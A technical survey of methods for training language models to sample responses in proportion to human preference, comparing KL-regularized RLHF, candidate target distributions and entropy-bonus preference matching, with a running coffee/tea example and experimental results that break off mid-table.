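# Fine-tuning language models to sample in proportion to preference

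## What it means to sample in proportion to preference

A language model answers a prompt by drawing a response at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. After a model's initial training on text, developers usually change this distribution by training the model further on human judgments of which responses are better. Most methods push the model toward the highest-scoring responses. If 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% prefer another, a model trained this way may give the majority's answer nearly every time. A smaller line of research tries to make the model sample in proportion to preference, which here means giving the majority's answer about 70% of the time and the minority's about 30%.

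### From comparisons to rewards

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a word from reinforcement learning for a rule that picks actions. Here the policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The *reference model* is the model before preference training.

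The training data are comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Annotators disagree a good deal: Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, quote agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two earlier projects. To turn such data into a training signal, developers fit a *reward model*, which gives each response y a score r(y). The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices:

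P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The odds of preferring A to B are exp(r(A) − r(B)). Equal rewards give a 50/50 split, and a reward gap of ln(70/30), about 0.847, gives a 70/30 split. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to every response's reward for a given prompt changes neither the implied preferences nor the best policy under the standard objective described below.

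The Plackett–Luce model extends this to many options. Each response's chance of being the top choice is its exponentiated reward over the sum for all responses:

P(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

Suppose the rewards imply that options A, B and C are the top choice 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A full ranking works like repeated choice from the remaining options, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.3. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a policy *preference matching* if it samples each option with its top-choice probability, here 50%, 30% and 20%.

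### Why the highest average reward leaves no minority

Ordinary reward maximization does not produce a preference-matching policy. Xiao and colleagues start from a question on which 51% of annotators prefer response A and 49% prefer response B. The reward gap is ln(51/49), or 0.04. If the policy gives A with probability q, its average reward is

r(B) + 0.04 q

This increases linearly with q, so it is highest at q = 1. A two-point majority is therefore enough to move the policy to 100/0.

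The best policy under this objective puts all its probability on the top-scoring text, or spreads it over several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues argue that this is true even with perfect exploration and a reward that captures human preferences exactly. They therefore reject the explanation that the optimizer is at fault, for instance for trying too few rare responses during training. A better optimizer would only bring the policy closer to 100/0. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same diagnosis for reinforcement learning problems with several comparably good solutions.

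### Measuring spread and difference

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(policy) = −Σ policy(y) ln policy(y)

Entropy is zero for a policy that always gives the same response. With two responses, it reaches its maximum of 0.693 at 50/50 and is 0.611 at 70/30. Entropy doesn't depend on which response has which share, so a 30/70 policy also scores 0.611. In practice, this means an entropy bonus can restore spread without specifying the proportions, as Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *MaD-RL*.

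Comparing a policy with a *target distribution*, the one that perfect optimization would reach, takes a measure of difference. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

Forward: KL(target || policy) = Σ target(y) ln [target(y) / policy(y)]

Reverse: KL(policy || target) = Σ policy(y) ln [policy(y) / target(y)]

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Forward KL averages over the target's responses, so it is large when the policy gives very little probability to responses that are common under the target, and infinite when the policy can't produce a response that the target can. Reverse KL averages over the policy's responses, so it is large when the policy often produces responses that are very unlikely under the target, and infinite when any of them are impossible under the target.

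Forward and reverse KL treat minority responses very differently. If the target is 70/30 and the policy's probability of giving the minority response shrinks to zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL levels off at ln(1/0.7), about 0.357. This is why forward KL is commonly called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also uses these labels. However, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the intuition behind them is unreliable when KL serves as a penalty for leaving the reference model, because the penalty changes the target itself.

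### The KL-regularized objective

Such a penalty is part of standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy maximizes

average reward − β KL(policy || reference)

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum in a few lines. Write the reward as β ln exp(r(y)/β) and fold it into the logarithm inside the KL term. The whole objective then equals −β KL(policy || target) + β ln Z, with

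target(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the *partition function*, the sum of reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Z does not depend on the policy, so changing the policy can improve the objective only by reducing the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals the target.

So a method that looks like reward maximization also minimizes the reverse KL divergence to a particular distribution. Korbak and colleagues interpret that distribution as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Their interpretation distinguishes two failures, choosing a target that does not express what people want and approximating a good target badly.

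Z is a sum over every possible text, and computing it is very expensive. For two responses, though, it cancels:

policy odds = reference odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) states the optimum in essentially this form. The exponent 1/β causes most of the problems.

### A running example: 70 to 30, starting from 90 to 10

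Xiao and colleagues use the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with coffee and tea as the two responses. Suppose people prefer coffee to tea 70 to 30, and the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time. The preference odds are 7/3 and the reference odds are 9.

With β = 1, the policy odds are 9 × 7/3 = 21. Coffee gets 21/22, or about 95.5%, and tea about 4.5%.

With β = 0.1, the preference odds are raised to the tenth power, which gives (7/3)^10, or about 4,784. Multiplying that by nine gives about 43,050, so tea gets roughly one response in 43,000, or 0.002%.

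Preference matching leaves the reference odds out and uses an exponent of one, so the odds are 7/3 and the split is 70/30.

| Policy | Coffee / tea (%) | Entropy | Forward KL from 70/30 | Reverse KL from 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90 / 10 | 0.325 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| Reward maximization | 100 / 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.357 |
| KL-regularized, β = 1 | 95.5 / 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.349 | 0.210 |
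| KL-regularized, β = 0.1 | 99.998 / 0.002 | 0.0003 | 2.59 | 0.356 |
| Preference matching | 70 / 30 | 0.611 | 0 | 0 |

No positive β gives 70/30 here. The reference model already suggests coffee too often, and the reward also favors coffee, so every KL-regularized optimum gives coffee more than 90%. Raising β only brings the policy back toward 90/10. If the reference model favored tea 90 to 10 instead, β = 1 would give coffee about 21% and β = 0.1 would give it 99.8%. If people were evenly split, the two rewards would be equal and the policy would keep the original reference model's 90/10 at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues stress this bias on their 2026 project page.

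The β = 0.1 row is within the usual range. Slocum and colleagues put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1, and Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. At 0.01, the odds in the example exceed 10^37 to 1. All of these odds are calculated at the optimum, and a real training run can stop well short of it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping reduces the bias, but training still moves the model toward the wrong optimum.

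*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims, by contrast, that the KL penalty prevents collapse. It proves that the regularized optimum gives every option nonzero probability as long as the reference does. The theorem is correct, but it allows the 30% option to appear in only one response in 43,000, so it offers that option very little protection.

### When proportions are worth having

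A model often should not sample in proportion to preference. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, a model should not assert it half the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore require preference matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste.

Surveys are the clearest case for sampling in proportion to preference. In a polling question used in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026), 53.8% of respondents called increasing education spending a top priority for the federal government, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% said it should not be done. A model that stands in for those respondents has to reproduce these percentages, so one that always answers "a top priority" is useless for the purpose. *Pluralistic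 Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the term "distributional pluralism" for the goal of matching response frequencies in a named population. It distinguishes this goal from covering the range of views people hold and from answering faithfully from a perspective the user specifies. A model can do either of those well and still get the frequencies wrong.

In writing, the reason to sample in proportion to preference is variety. If readers barely care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, the comparisons will be near 50/50, yet Slocum and colleagues note that a model at the standard optimum uses one of them almost every time. Researchers dispute how serious this sameness is in practice. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models repeat themselves on open-ended prompts and also resemble one another strikingly. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed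 three of its central results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that much of the measured similarity arises because the responses answer the same prompt, though some remains after a stricter comparison. They also found that prompting alone reliably raises diversity.

Sampling in proportion to preference is also useful for solving hard problems through repeated attempts. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic geometry and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. A policy that keeps the 60/40 split will try coordinates at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%. The KL-regularized optimum at β = 0.1, starting from a reference model that uses each method equally often, tries coordinates only 1.7% of the time, so its chance of trying them at least once in ten attempts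 is about 16%.

Evidence from real training runs is mixed. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often raises success on a single try but lowers success within a large number of tries. But *AuXSpec* (2026), which studies models that write formal program specifications, found that the model after reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its starting point at every number of attempts. With up to 256 tries per problem, it solved 96.3% of problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. So reward maximization does not always reduce coverage, at least where the starting model is still missing many solutions.

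### The families of objectives

Researchers have proposed several kinds of objective for getting closer to a chosen split:

- Preference-matching regularizers add an entropy term to the reward so that the optimum equals the reward model's choice probabilities.
- Objectives with separate weights split the KL penalty into an entropy part and a reference part, and set the strength of each independently.
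- Distributional policy gradients start from an explicit target and weight each of the policy's samples by its target probability divided by its policy probability.
- f-divergence methods also start from an explicit target, but let the developer choose the measure of difference from a family that includes both directions of KL.
- GFlowNet objectives train a model to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward.
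- Outcome-matching rewards sort responses into categories, such as the opinion each one expresses, and give more credit to categories that turn up less often than the target asks.

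## Choosing the target distribution

Preference training requires choosing a target distribution and a method for moving the model toward it. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) argues that earlier work mostly failed to separate these choices. In standard RLHF, for instance, a developer picks a reward and a β, and the target follows from them, even if it isn't what the developer wanted. If the model can represent the target exactly, every divergence in the paper's framework reaches its minimum there, so a better training method can't fix a bad target.

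A nonnegative weight for each text is enough to define the target, so the developer doesn't need to be able to sample from it. Researchers call such a set of weights an *energy-based model*. It can score a finished text but can't generate one, because it has no token-by-token probabilities.

### Five candidate targets

The most direct choice is the preference-matching policy, exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), also called the softmax of the reward. It gives 70/30 for the drinks regardless of the reference model's probabilities. But the sum covers every possible text. OPT-1.3B, one of the models that Xiao and colleagues train, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^47 strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. If a sensible answer scores 20 points higher than a typical gibberish string, each gibberish string has about two billionths of the answer's weight, but together they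 outweigh it by a factor of about 10^38. Xiao and colleagues therefore restrict the softmax to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model. The reference model then determines which texts are eligible, but not their relative shares.

The second candidate is the standard RLHF target, reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Xiao and colleagues point out that it equals the softmax only if β = 1 and the reference model gives every response the same probability, which no real language model does. Replacing the KL penalty with a different f-divergence leaves the reference model's bias in place, and the target then differs from the softmax even with β = 1 and a uniform reference.

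It is possible to get 70/30 from this target by changing the reward. In a toy problem with two bell curves, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward that is positive where the reference model gives too little probability and negative where it gives too much:

r(y) = β ln [desired(y) / reference(y)]

The exponential then cancels the reference model exactly. For the drinks at β = 1, coffee needs a reward of ln(70/90), or −0.25, and tea needs ln(30/10), or 1.10. Tea's reward has to be 1.35 higher than coffee's, even though people prefer coffee. This reward no longer measures preference, and it has to change whenever the reference model does.

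A third target filters the reference model with a yes/no test b(y), which equals 1 for texts that pass and 0 for the rest:

target(y) = reference(y) × b(y) / Z

Go and colleagues give a ban on curse words as an example of a filter. For a filter, Z is the share of the reference model's outputs that pass. If the reference model suggests coffee 72% of the time and tea 8%, and names no drink in the other 20%, a filter that requires a drink has Z = 0.8 and produces a target of 90% coffee and 10% tea. So the filter keeps the reference model's bias toward coffee in full.

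Filtering keeps the reference model's proportions among acceptable answers, which is a flaw for drinks but can be an advantage for proofs. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses the filtered distribution as its target for proofs in Lean, where a computer can check each proof. Of all distributions that produce only correct proofs, it is the closest to the reference model, measured by KL(target || reference). If the reference model proves a theorem by induction 6% of the time, by contradiction 2% of the time, and otherwise fails, the filtered distribution uses induction 75% of the time and contradiction 25%.

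Kruszewski and colleagues also prove that the standard RLHF target approaches the filter as β goes to zero, if the reward is a yes/no test. A small β does much less harm here than in the drinks example. At β = 0.1, the theorem prover's target succeeds 99.95% of the time, and its successes still split 75/25 because all correct proofs have the same reward.

Some requirements apply to the whole distribution and not to any one text. Go and colleagues mention a 50% gender balance among the people a model writes about. The fourth target handles these by reweighting the reference model:

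target(y) = reference(y) × exp(Σ λᵢ φᵢ(y)) / Z

Each φᵢ is a feature of the text, and training toward an explicit target includes fitting the coefficients λᵢ so that the features' averages match the set levels. For the drinks, let φ be 1 if the response suggests coffee and 0 otherwise, with a required average of 0.7. The odds must satisfy 9 × exp(λ) = 7/3, so λ = −1.35, the same correction as before. Here the developer needs only the 70% figure, which could come from a survey, and not a reward model. The reference model still determines how the coffee responses are worded. The target controls only the specified averages, so a model with a 50% gender balance could still make every doctor a man and every nurse a woman.

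The last candidate makes probability proportional to the raw reward:

target(y) = r(y) / Σ r(y′)

GFlowNets use this target, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* applies it to outcomes through inverse probability scaling. It works if the rewards are positive and their ratios are meaningful, as with vote shares of 0.7 and 0.3. It doesn't suit Bradley–Terry rewards, because only their differences matter. If coffee has a reward of 0.847 and tea has 0, the raw-reward target gives coffee 100% and tea 0%. Adding 1 to both rewards changes the split to 65/35, and adding 10 changes it to 52/48, although the preferences are the same. Adding a KL penalty to inverse probability scaling produces a compromise with the reference model, so with vote shares as rewards, coffee would end up between 70% and 90%.

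Xiao and colleagues explain when each formula is right by generalizing the Bradley–Terry choice model. They replace its exponential with any positive increasing function g, so that people choose A over B with probability g(r(A)) / [g(r(A)) + g(r(B))]. The matching target is then proportional to g(r(y)), which is the raw reward when g(r) = r. The target therefore has to use the same function as the choice model that produced the rewards. Xiao and colleagues leave open which function describes people best.

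| Target | Coffee / tea (%) | Role of the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax of the reward | 70 / 30 | None in the split |
| Reference × exp(r/β), β = 1 | 95.5 / 4.5 | Its odds multiply the preference odds |
| Filtered reference, both drinks pass | 90 / 10 | Sets the split |
| Reference reweighted to 70% coffee | 70 / 30 | Sets only the wording for each drink |
| Raw reward, using vote shares | 70 / 30 | None |
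| Raw reward, using Bradley–Terry rewards of 1.847 and 1 | 65 / 35 | None |

### What exact proportions require

The softmax target reproduces people's preferences only if the rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, with no extra temperature. Doubling the rewards squares the odds, which turns a 70/30 preference into 84/16, and halving them turns it into 60/40. Xiao and colleagues prove that fitting a reward model to unlimited comparisons recovers the true rewards if people choose according to Bradley–Terry. Real datasets are finite, and in their experiments they also try dividing the fitted reward by 0.1 or 0.5 because the result may be closer to the true reward. That may be so, but each divisor defines a different target, so at most one of them can match the true reward.

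The reward model also has to be calibrated, so that when it predicts a 70/30 split, about 70% of people choose the favored response. A correct ranking doesn't ensure this, because reward gaps of 0.1 and 3 both rank coffee first but imply splits of 52/48 and 95/5. Developers can check calibration by collecting new comparisons on which the model predicts about 70/30 and counting how often people choose the favored response. Even if the model is calibrated, its proportions are those of the annotators, and Xiao and colleagues warn that a labeling team may not represent the wider population.

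Preferences must also be free of cycles for a reward model to represent them. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher reward. They prove that, if there are no ties, such a reward exists if and only if there is no *Condorcet cycle*, a loop in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

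Majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No rewards can satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes makes all three rewards equal and predicts 50/50 for every pair, when the true split is 67/33. The softmax target then gives each response one third, which matches the share of people who rank it first even though the reward model is wrong about every pair.

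Even without cycles, the proportions may be wrong, because Liu and colleagues' standard concerns only which side wins. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, Bradley–Terry requires 69% to prefer A to C. If the real figure is 90%, the preferences still form no cycle, but no Bradley–Terry reward fits all three votes.

Liu and colleagues find by simulation that, with three responses, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. They also prove that with three or more labelers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. From this they conclude that reward-based training can't fully capture human preferences.

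The theorem doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it is about the votes of a finite panel. Each labeler draws a ranking by the repeated-choice rule of the Plackett–Luce model. In a large population of such labelers, the pairwise preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly and contain no cycles. The cycles arise by chance when a few people vote on a great many responses of similar appeal. A reward model can estimate the population's odds without reproducing every panel's votes. Cycles in whole populations would be a more serious problem, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence of cyclic preferences in real-world data.

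### Why a game doesn't give the proportions either

Nash learning from human feedback handles cycles by dropping the reward model. Two policies compete, and each is trained to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium gives probability to several responses if and only if no single response beats all the others by majority vote. In the three-way cycle, each response gets a third. But in the running example coffee beats tea, so the equilibrium is 100/0, the same as with plain reward maximization.

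Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, consider replacing the payoff with any smooth function of the preference between two responses. They prove that no such function makes the preference-matching policy the unique equilibrium in general, even if people's preferences follow Bradley–Terry perfectly.

The proof assumes that a response always has the same payoff against itself, and that every other payoff is f(x), where x is the ratio of the two responses' target probabilities. Neither the self-payoff nor f may depend on n, the number of possible responses. If the target is the only equilibrium, a policy that plays it must earn the same average payoff against every opposing response. This must hold for every target, so it must still hold after a little probability is moved from one response to another. Comparing the averages before and after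 the move shows that f(x) + x f′(x) must be constant, so f(x) = a + b/x. Unless b = 0, equal averages then require a to depend on n, which contradicts the assumptions. If b = 0, all payoffs must be equal, so every policy is an equilibrium and the target is not the only one.

If n is known, a suitable payoff exists. For the two drinks, one such payoff is 1 for either drink against itself, −3/7 for coffee against tea, and −7/3 for tea against coffee. A policy that chooses coffee 70% of the time then averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 7/3 = 0 against coffee and −0.7 × 3/7 + 0.3 = 0 against tea, and 70/30 is the only equilibrium. For open-ended text, however, n is enormous and unknown. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a continuous but non-smooth payoff could work, and whether adding a regularizer to the game would help. Their theorem doesn't rule out proportional sampling by other means, such as adding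 entropy to an ordinary reward.

### The paraphrase problem

Even a perfect reward model can give the wrong split between answers, because the softmax assigns probability to texts and an answer can have many wordings. Suppose there is one text for option A, with weight 0.7, and ten texts for option B, with weight 0.3 each. In any comparison between an A text and a B text, 70% of people choose A. But the B texts have a total weight of 3, so the policy gives B with probability 3/3.7, or about 81%, and B would be more likely than A even with only three wordings.

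Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. A choice model of this kind predicts that painting half the buses a new color will draw commuters away from their cars. The error comes from assuming that each new option takes probability from all the others in proportion to their probabilities, when a paraphrase of B should mostly take it from other B texts. The problem is severe for language because a long answer has far more possible wordings than a short one. The raw-reward target has the same defect if it applies to texts.

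Multiplying by the reference model largely prevents an answer from gaining probability just because it can be worded in more ways. Suppose the reference model gives A 50% in its single wording and gives each of the ten B texts 5%. With β = 1, A has a weight of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the B texts together have 10 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is 70/30 again. Extra wordings divide the reference model's probability for B without adding to it. However, any bias in the reference model's split between A and B carries over to the target. Reweighting the reference model by answer avoids both problems, because it sets the total probability of each answer and keeps the relative probabilities of that answer's wordings. Methods that train on outcomes instead of whole texts have the same aim. Both approaches need a reliable way to tell which answer a text gives.

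### Which prompts suit a proportional target

Xiao and colleagues exclude prompts with a single correct answer. They also leave out some others because the reward model may not generalize well to them, in which case its proportions aren't worth matching. Their example of a suitable case is a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The right decision could depend on whether customers split 90/10 or 20/80, and a model that always names the favorite doesn't show the split.

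The filtered reference fits better for problems with checkable answers, because it removes wrong answers and keeps the variety among right ones. To simulate a survey, a developer can use the published percentages directly as feature averages. A developer can also use a different target for each kind of prompt, but then has to sort the prompts correctly.

Another objection, which applies to matters of taste, is that some disagreement between annotators is error. If everyone prefers A but annotators mark the wrong response 20% of the time, a proportional policy gives B 20% of the time, although nobody wants it. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators disagree 37% of the time in their training dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this to random noise. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 37% disagreement rate, but as a sign of how diverse preferences are. Slocum and colleagues think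 overweighting the majority can help when the variation is noise, because it cancels random mistakes as a majority vote does.

Slocum and colleagues also reply that some random variation is worth keeping, such as an annotator's near-random choice between two synonyms. Their best results came from settings between standard training and full proportionality, and they suggest label noise as one possible reason.

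Sharpening the distribution is a crude remedy for noise, however, because it shrinks real minority preferences along with the errors. Suppose the true split is 70/30 and annotators mark the wrong drink 10% of the time. The data then show 66/34, and squaring the odds gives 79/21, which is further from the truth. The same data could also come from a population in which everyone prefers coffee and annotators err 34% of the time. Asking the same annotators twice would help to distinguish the two cases. If errors are independent, people would contradict themselves 18% of the time in the first case and 45% in the second.

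## Adding an entropy bonus so that the policy matches the reward model

A game between two policies can't in general be designed to converge to the softmax of the reward, but ordinary reinforcement learning can reach it if the objective includes the policy's entropy as a bonus. Xiao and colleagues derived this bonus and call the method *preference-matching RLHF*. Their paper later appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, according to Penn DBEI, the University of Pennsylvania's biostatistics department. The mathematics is short and exact, but the method fails when applied directly to text, and the repaired version matches the reward model only loosely.

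### Deriving the bonus

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to response y, and add to the reward an unknown function R of that probability:

average of [r(y) + R(π(y))]

Xiao and colleagues look for every R for which the softmax of the reward is the best policy. They assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the true optimum, so each prompt is a separate problem. With k possible responses, the policy maximizes Σ πᵢ [rᵢ + R(πᵢ)], subject to the probabilities adding up to one.

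At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. The derivative must therefore be the same for every response:

rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢ R′(πᵢ) = constant

Now require the softmax to satisfy this condition. Under the softmax, rᵢ equals ln πᵢ plus a term that is the same for all responses, so

R(π) + π R′(π) = −ln π + constant

Differentiating removes the constant:

π R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

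The first two terms are the second derivative of πR(π), which makes the equation easy to solve. Integrating −1/π twice and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

C₁ adds the same amount to every response, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Xiao and colleagues use it to shift the average reward to zero, which helps stabilize training. C₂/π grows very large for rare responses, but its average is Σ πᵢ × C₂/πᵢ = kC₂ for every policy. Only −ln π affects which policy is best, and the average of −ln π is the policy's entropy.

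This shows that no other bonus of this form will do. To show that entropy is enough, write r(y) as ln exp(r(y)) and let Z be the sum of exp(r(y)) over all responses. Then

average reward + entropy = ln Z − KL(policy || softmax)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the left side is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to the softmax. In the drinks example, with rewards of 0.847 for coffee and 0 for tea, the pieces are:

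| Coffee / tea (%) | Average reward | Entropy | Sum | Shortfall from the best sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.424 | 0.693 | 1.117 | 0.087 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.593 | 0.611 | 1.204 | 0 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.763 | 0.325 | 1.088 | 0.116 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.847 | 0 | 0.847 | 0.357 |

The shortfall in each row is exactly the reverse KL from 70/30.

In training, the policy receives r(y) − ln π(y) for each response y it samples, so rarer responses get a larger bonus. A policy that picks coffee 90% of the time and tea 10% gets 0.847 + 0.105 = 0.95 for coffee and 0 + 2.303 = 2.30 for tea, so training pushes it toward tea. At 70/30, both drinks get 1.204, and training no longer pushes the policy toward either one.

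Using the bonus doesn't require knowing the target probabilities or the number of possible responses, so the impossibility result for games doesn't apply. Xiao and colleagues also let R differ from response to response and find that this adds nothing useful. The standard KL penalty doesn't fit the resulting formula because the penalty includes the term β ln reference(y).

The May 2024 version of the paper extends the bonus to choice models that replace the Bradley–Terry exponential with another increasing function g, but this extension is incorrect. Its proof assumes that multiplying all the values of g by a constant shifts the corresponding rewards by a constant, which is true only when g is exponential. For example, if g(r) = r and the rewards are 7 for coffee and 3 for tea, people choose coffee 70% of the time. The proposed bonus is then −π/2, and the best policy under it always chooses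 coffee. Using ln g(r) as the reward and keeping the entropy bonus fixes this and gives a 70/30 split.

### The link to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Adding entropy to a reward is an old idea. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds it with an adjustable weight, usually to encourage exploration or make a policy more robust. With weight w, the best policy is proportional to exp(r(y)/w), so a weight of 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the rewards and keeping the weight at 1. Preference matching is the special case w = 1.

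Xiao and colleagues describe their objective as free of tuning for this reason, but that is true only if the reward model is on the right scale. Dividing the fitted reward by a constant, as they do in their experiments, has the same effect on the optimum as changing the entropy weight.

They also connect the bonus to robustness. Suppose an adversary can alter the rewards within a fixed budget, and the policy must maximize its average reward in the worst case. A policy that always outputs "coffee" is vulnerable, because the adversary can use the whole budget to lower coffee's reward. For a suitable budget, the best policy is the one that maximizes reward plus entropy.

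### Why the bonus fails on raw text

The method went badly wrong on real language models. Xiao and colleagues measured *perplexity*, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to each token, on 12,500 test examples. A perplexity of 7 means that the model gives a typical token a probability of one in seven. OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, had a perplexity of about 7 after KL-regularized training and 2343.56 after preference-matching training. The gap was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, a larger Meta model, at 5.48 against 7.15, but some of its outputs were plainly broken, including one that repeated the word "thank" over and over.

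This probably happens because nonsense texts vastly outnumber sensible answers, so the softmax over all texts gives them far more total weight. The problem gets much worse with length, because each additional token multiplies the number of possible strings by 50,272, the size of OPT's vocabulary. To offset this, a single sensible answer needs another ln 50,272 ≈ 10.8 points of reward per token, or 108 points for ten tokens and 1,083 for a hundred. A reward gap of 3 already corresponds to a 95/5 preference, so no realistic reward model produces gaps this large.

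The same problem appears in the bonus for each token. A model that picks tokens uniformly at random gets an entropy bonus of 10.8 points per token, while one with a steady perplexity of 7 gets about 1.9. Over a hundred tokens, the random model gets almost 900 points more than the other.

The reward model was trained on people's comparisons of ordinary responses, so it can't be relied on to give random strings low scores either.

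The counting argument explains what the optimum looks like but only partly fits the actual failures. At the optimum, OPT would choose almost uniformly among all its tokens, with a perplexity near 50,000. A model that repeats "thank" produces very predictable text, which an entropy bonus discourages. Xiao and colleagues offer the size of the response space only as a possible cause, and the Llama loops suggest that something else also went wrong in training.

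### Limiting the bonus to plausible responses

Their repair, *conditional preference matching*, gives the full entropy bonus only to responses that the reference model considers reasonably likely. For a threshold α, the policy receives

r(y) − ln π(y), if reference(y) ≥ α

r(y) − ln [π(y)/reference(y)], if reference(y) < α

Below the threshold, this is the standard KL-regularized objective with β = 1. Setting α to 0 recovers the original method, and setting it to 1 gives standard training for nearly every response.

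Xiao and colleagues prove that, among the responses above the threshold, the best policy's relative probabilities equal the softmax of the reward. The proof works for any set of allowed responses, so the threshold is only one way to choose the set, and they concede that their choice is somewhat arbitrary. They first considered forbidding responses outside the set outright, but found that this would create too many constraints to optimize.

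The guarantee doesn't cover comparisons across the threshold. The best policy gives a response above it a weight of exp(r(y)), and a response below it reference(y) × exp(r(y)). In the drinks example, where the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%:

- With α = 0.1 or lower, both drinks clear the threshold, and the split is 70/30.
- With α = 0.3 or 0.5, only coffee clears it. Coffee's weight is 7/3 and tea's is 0.1, so the split is 95.9/4.1.
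- With α above 0.9, neither clears it, and the split is the standard 95.5/4.5.

So a threshold that is too high gives the minority drink a slightly lower probability than standard training does. This matters because preference matching should restore answers that the reference model underweights. A low threshold protects such answers but also lets in more nonsense.

### The experiments on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B

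Xiao and colleagues tested the conditional version on a public dataset of human comparisons with 112,000 training and 12,500 test examples. They used 20% of the data for initial fine-tuning, 40% to fit the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). They tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and divided the reward by a constant β of 0.1, 0.5 or 1. They compared each setting with KL-regularized training on the same scaled reward.

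Their main measure is *preference-matching divergence*. For each test prompt they generate two responses, A and B, and calculate the policy's preference between them:

policy preference for A = π(A) / [π(A) + π(B)]

The reward model's preference is calculated the same way, with exp(r) in place of π. The score is KL(policy preference || reward model's preference), averaged over prompts. A score of zero means the two preferences match on every pair. If the two responses are coffee and tea, a policy that splits 95.5/4.5 between them scores 0.210.

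The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| β | Training | Preference-matching divergence | Length (tokens) | Perplexity | Entropy | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | α = 0.1 | 1.33 | 256 | 6.17 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | α = 0.3 | 1.37 | 246 | 5.74 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | α = 0.5 | 1.40 | 207 | 5.55 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | KL-regularized | 1.53 | 131 | 5.48 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | α = 0.1 | 1.58 | 256 | 7.17 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
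| 0.5 | α = 0.3 | 1.46 | 253 | 5.57 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
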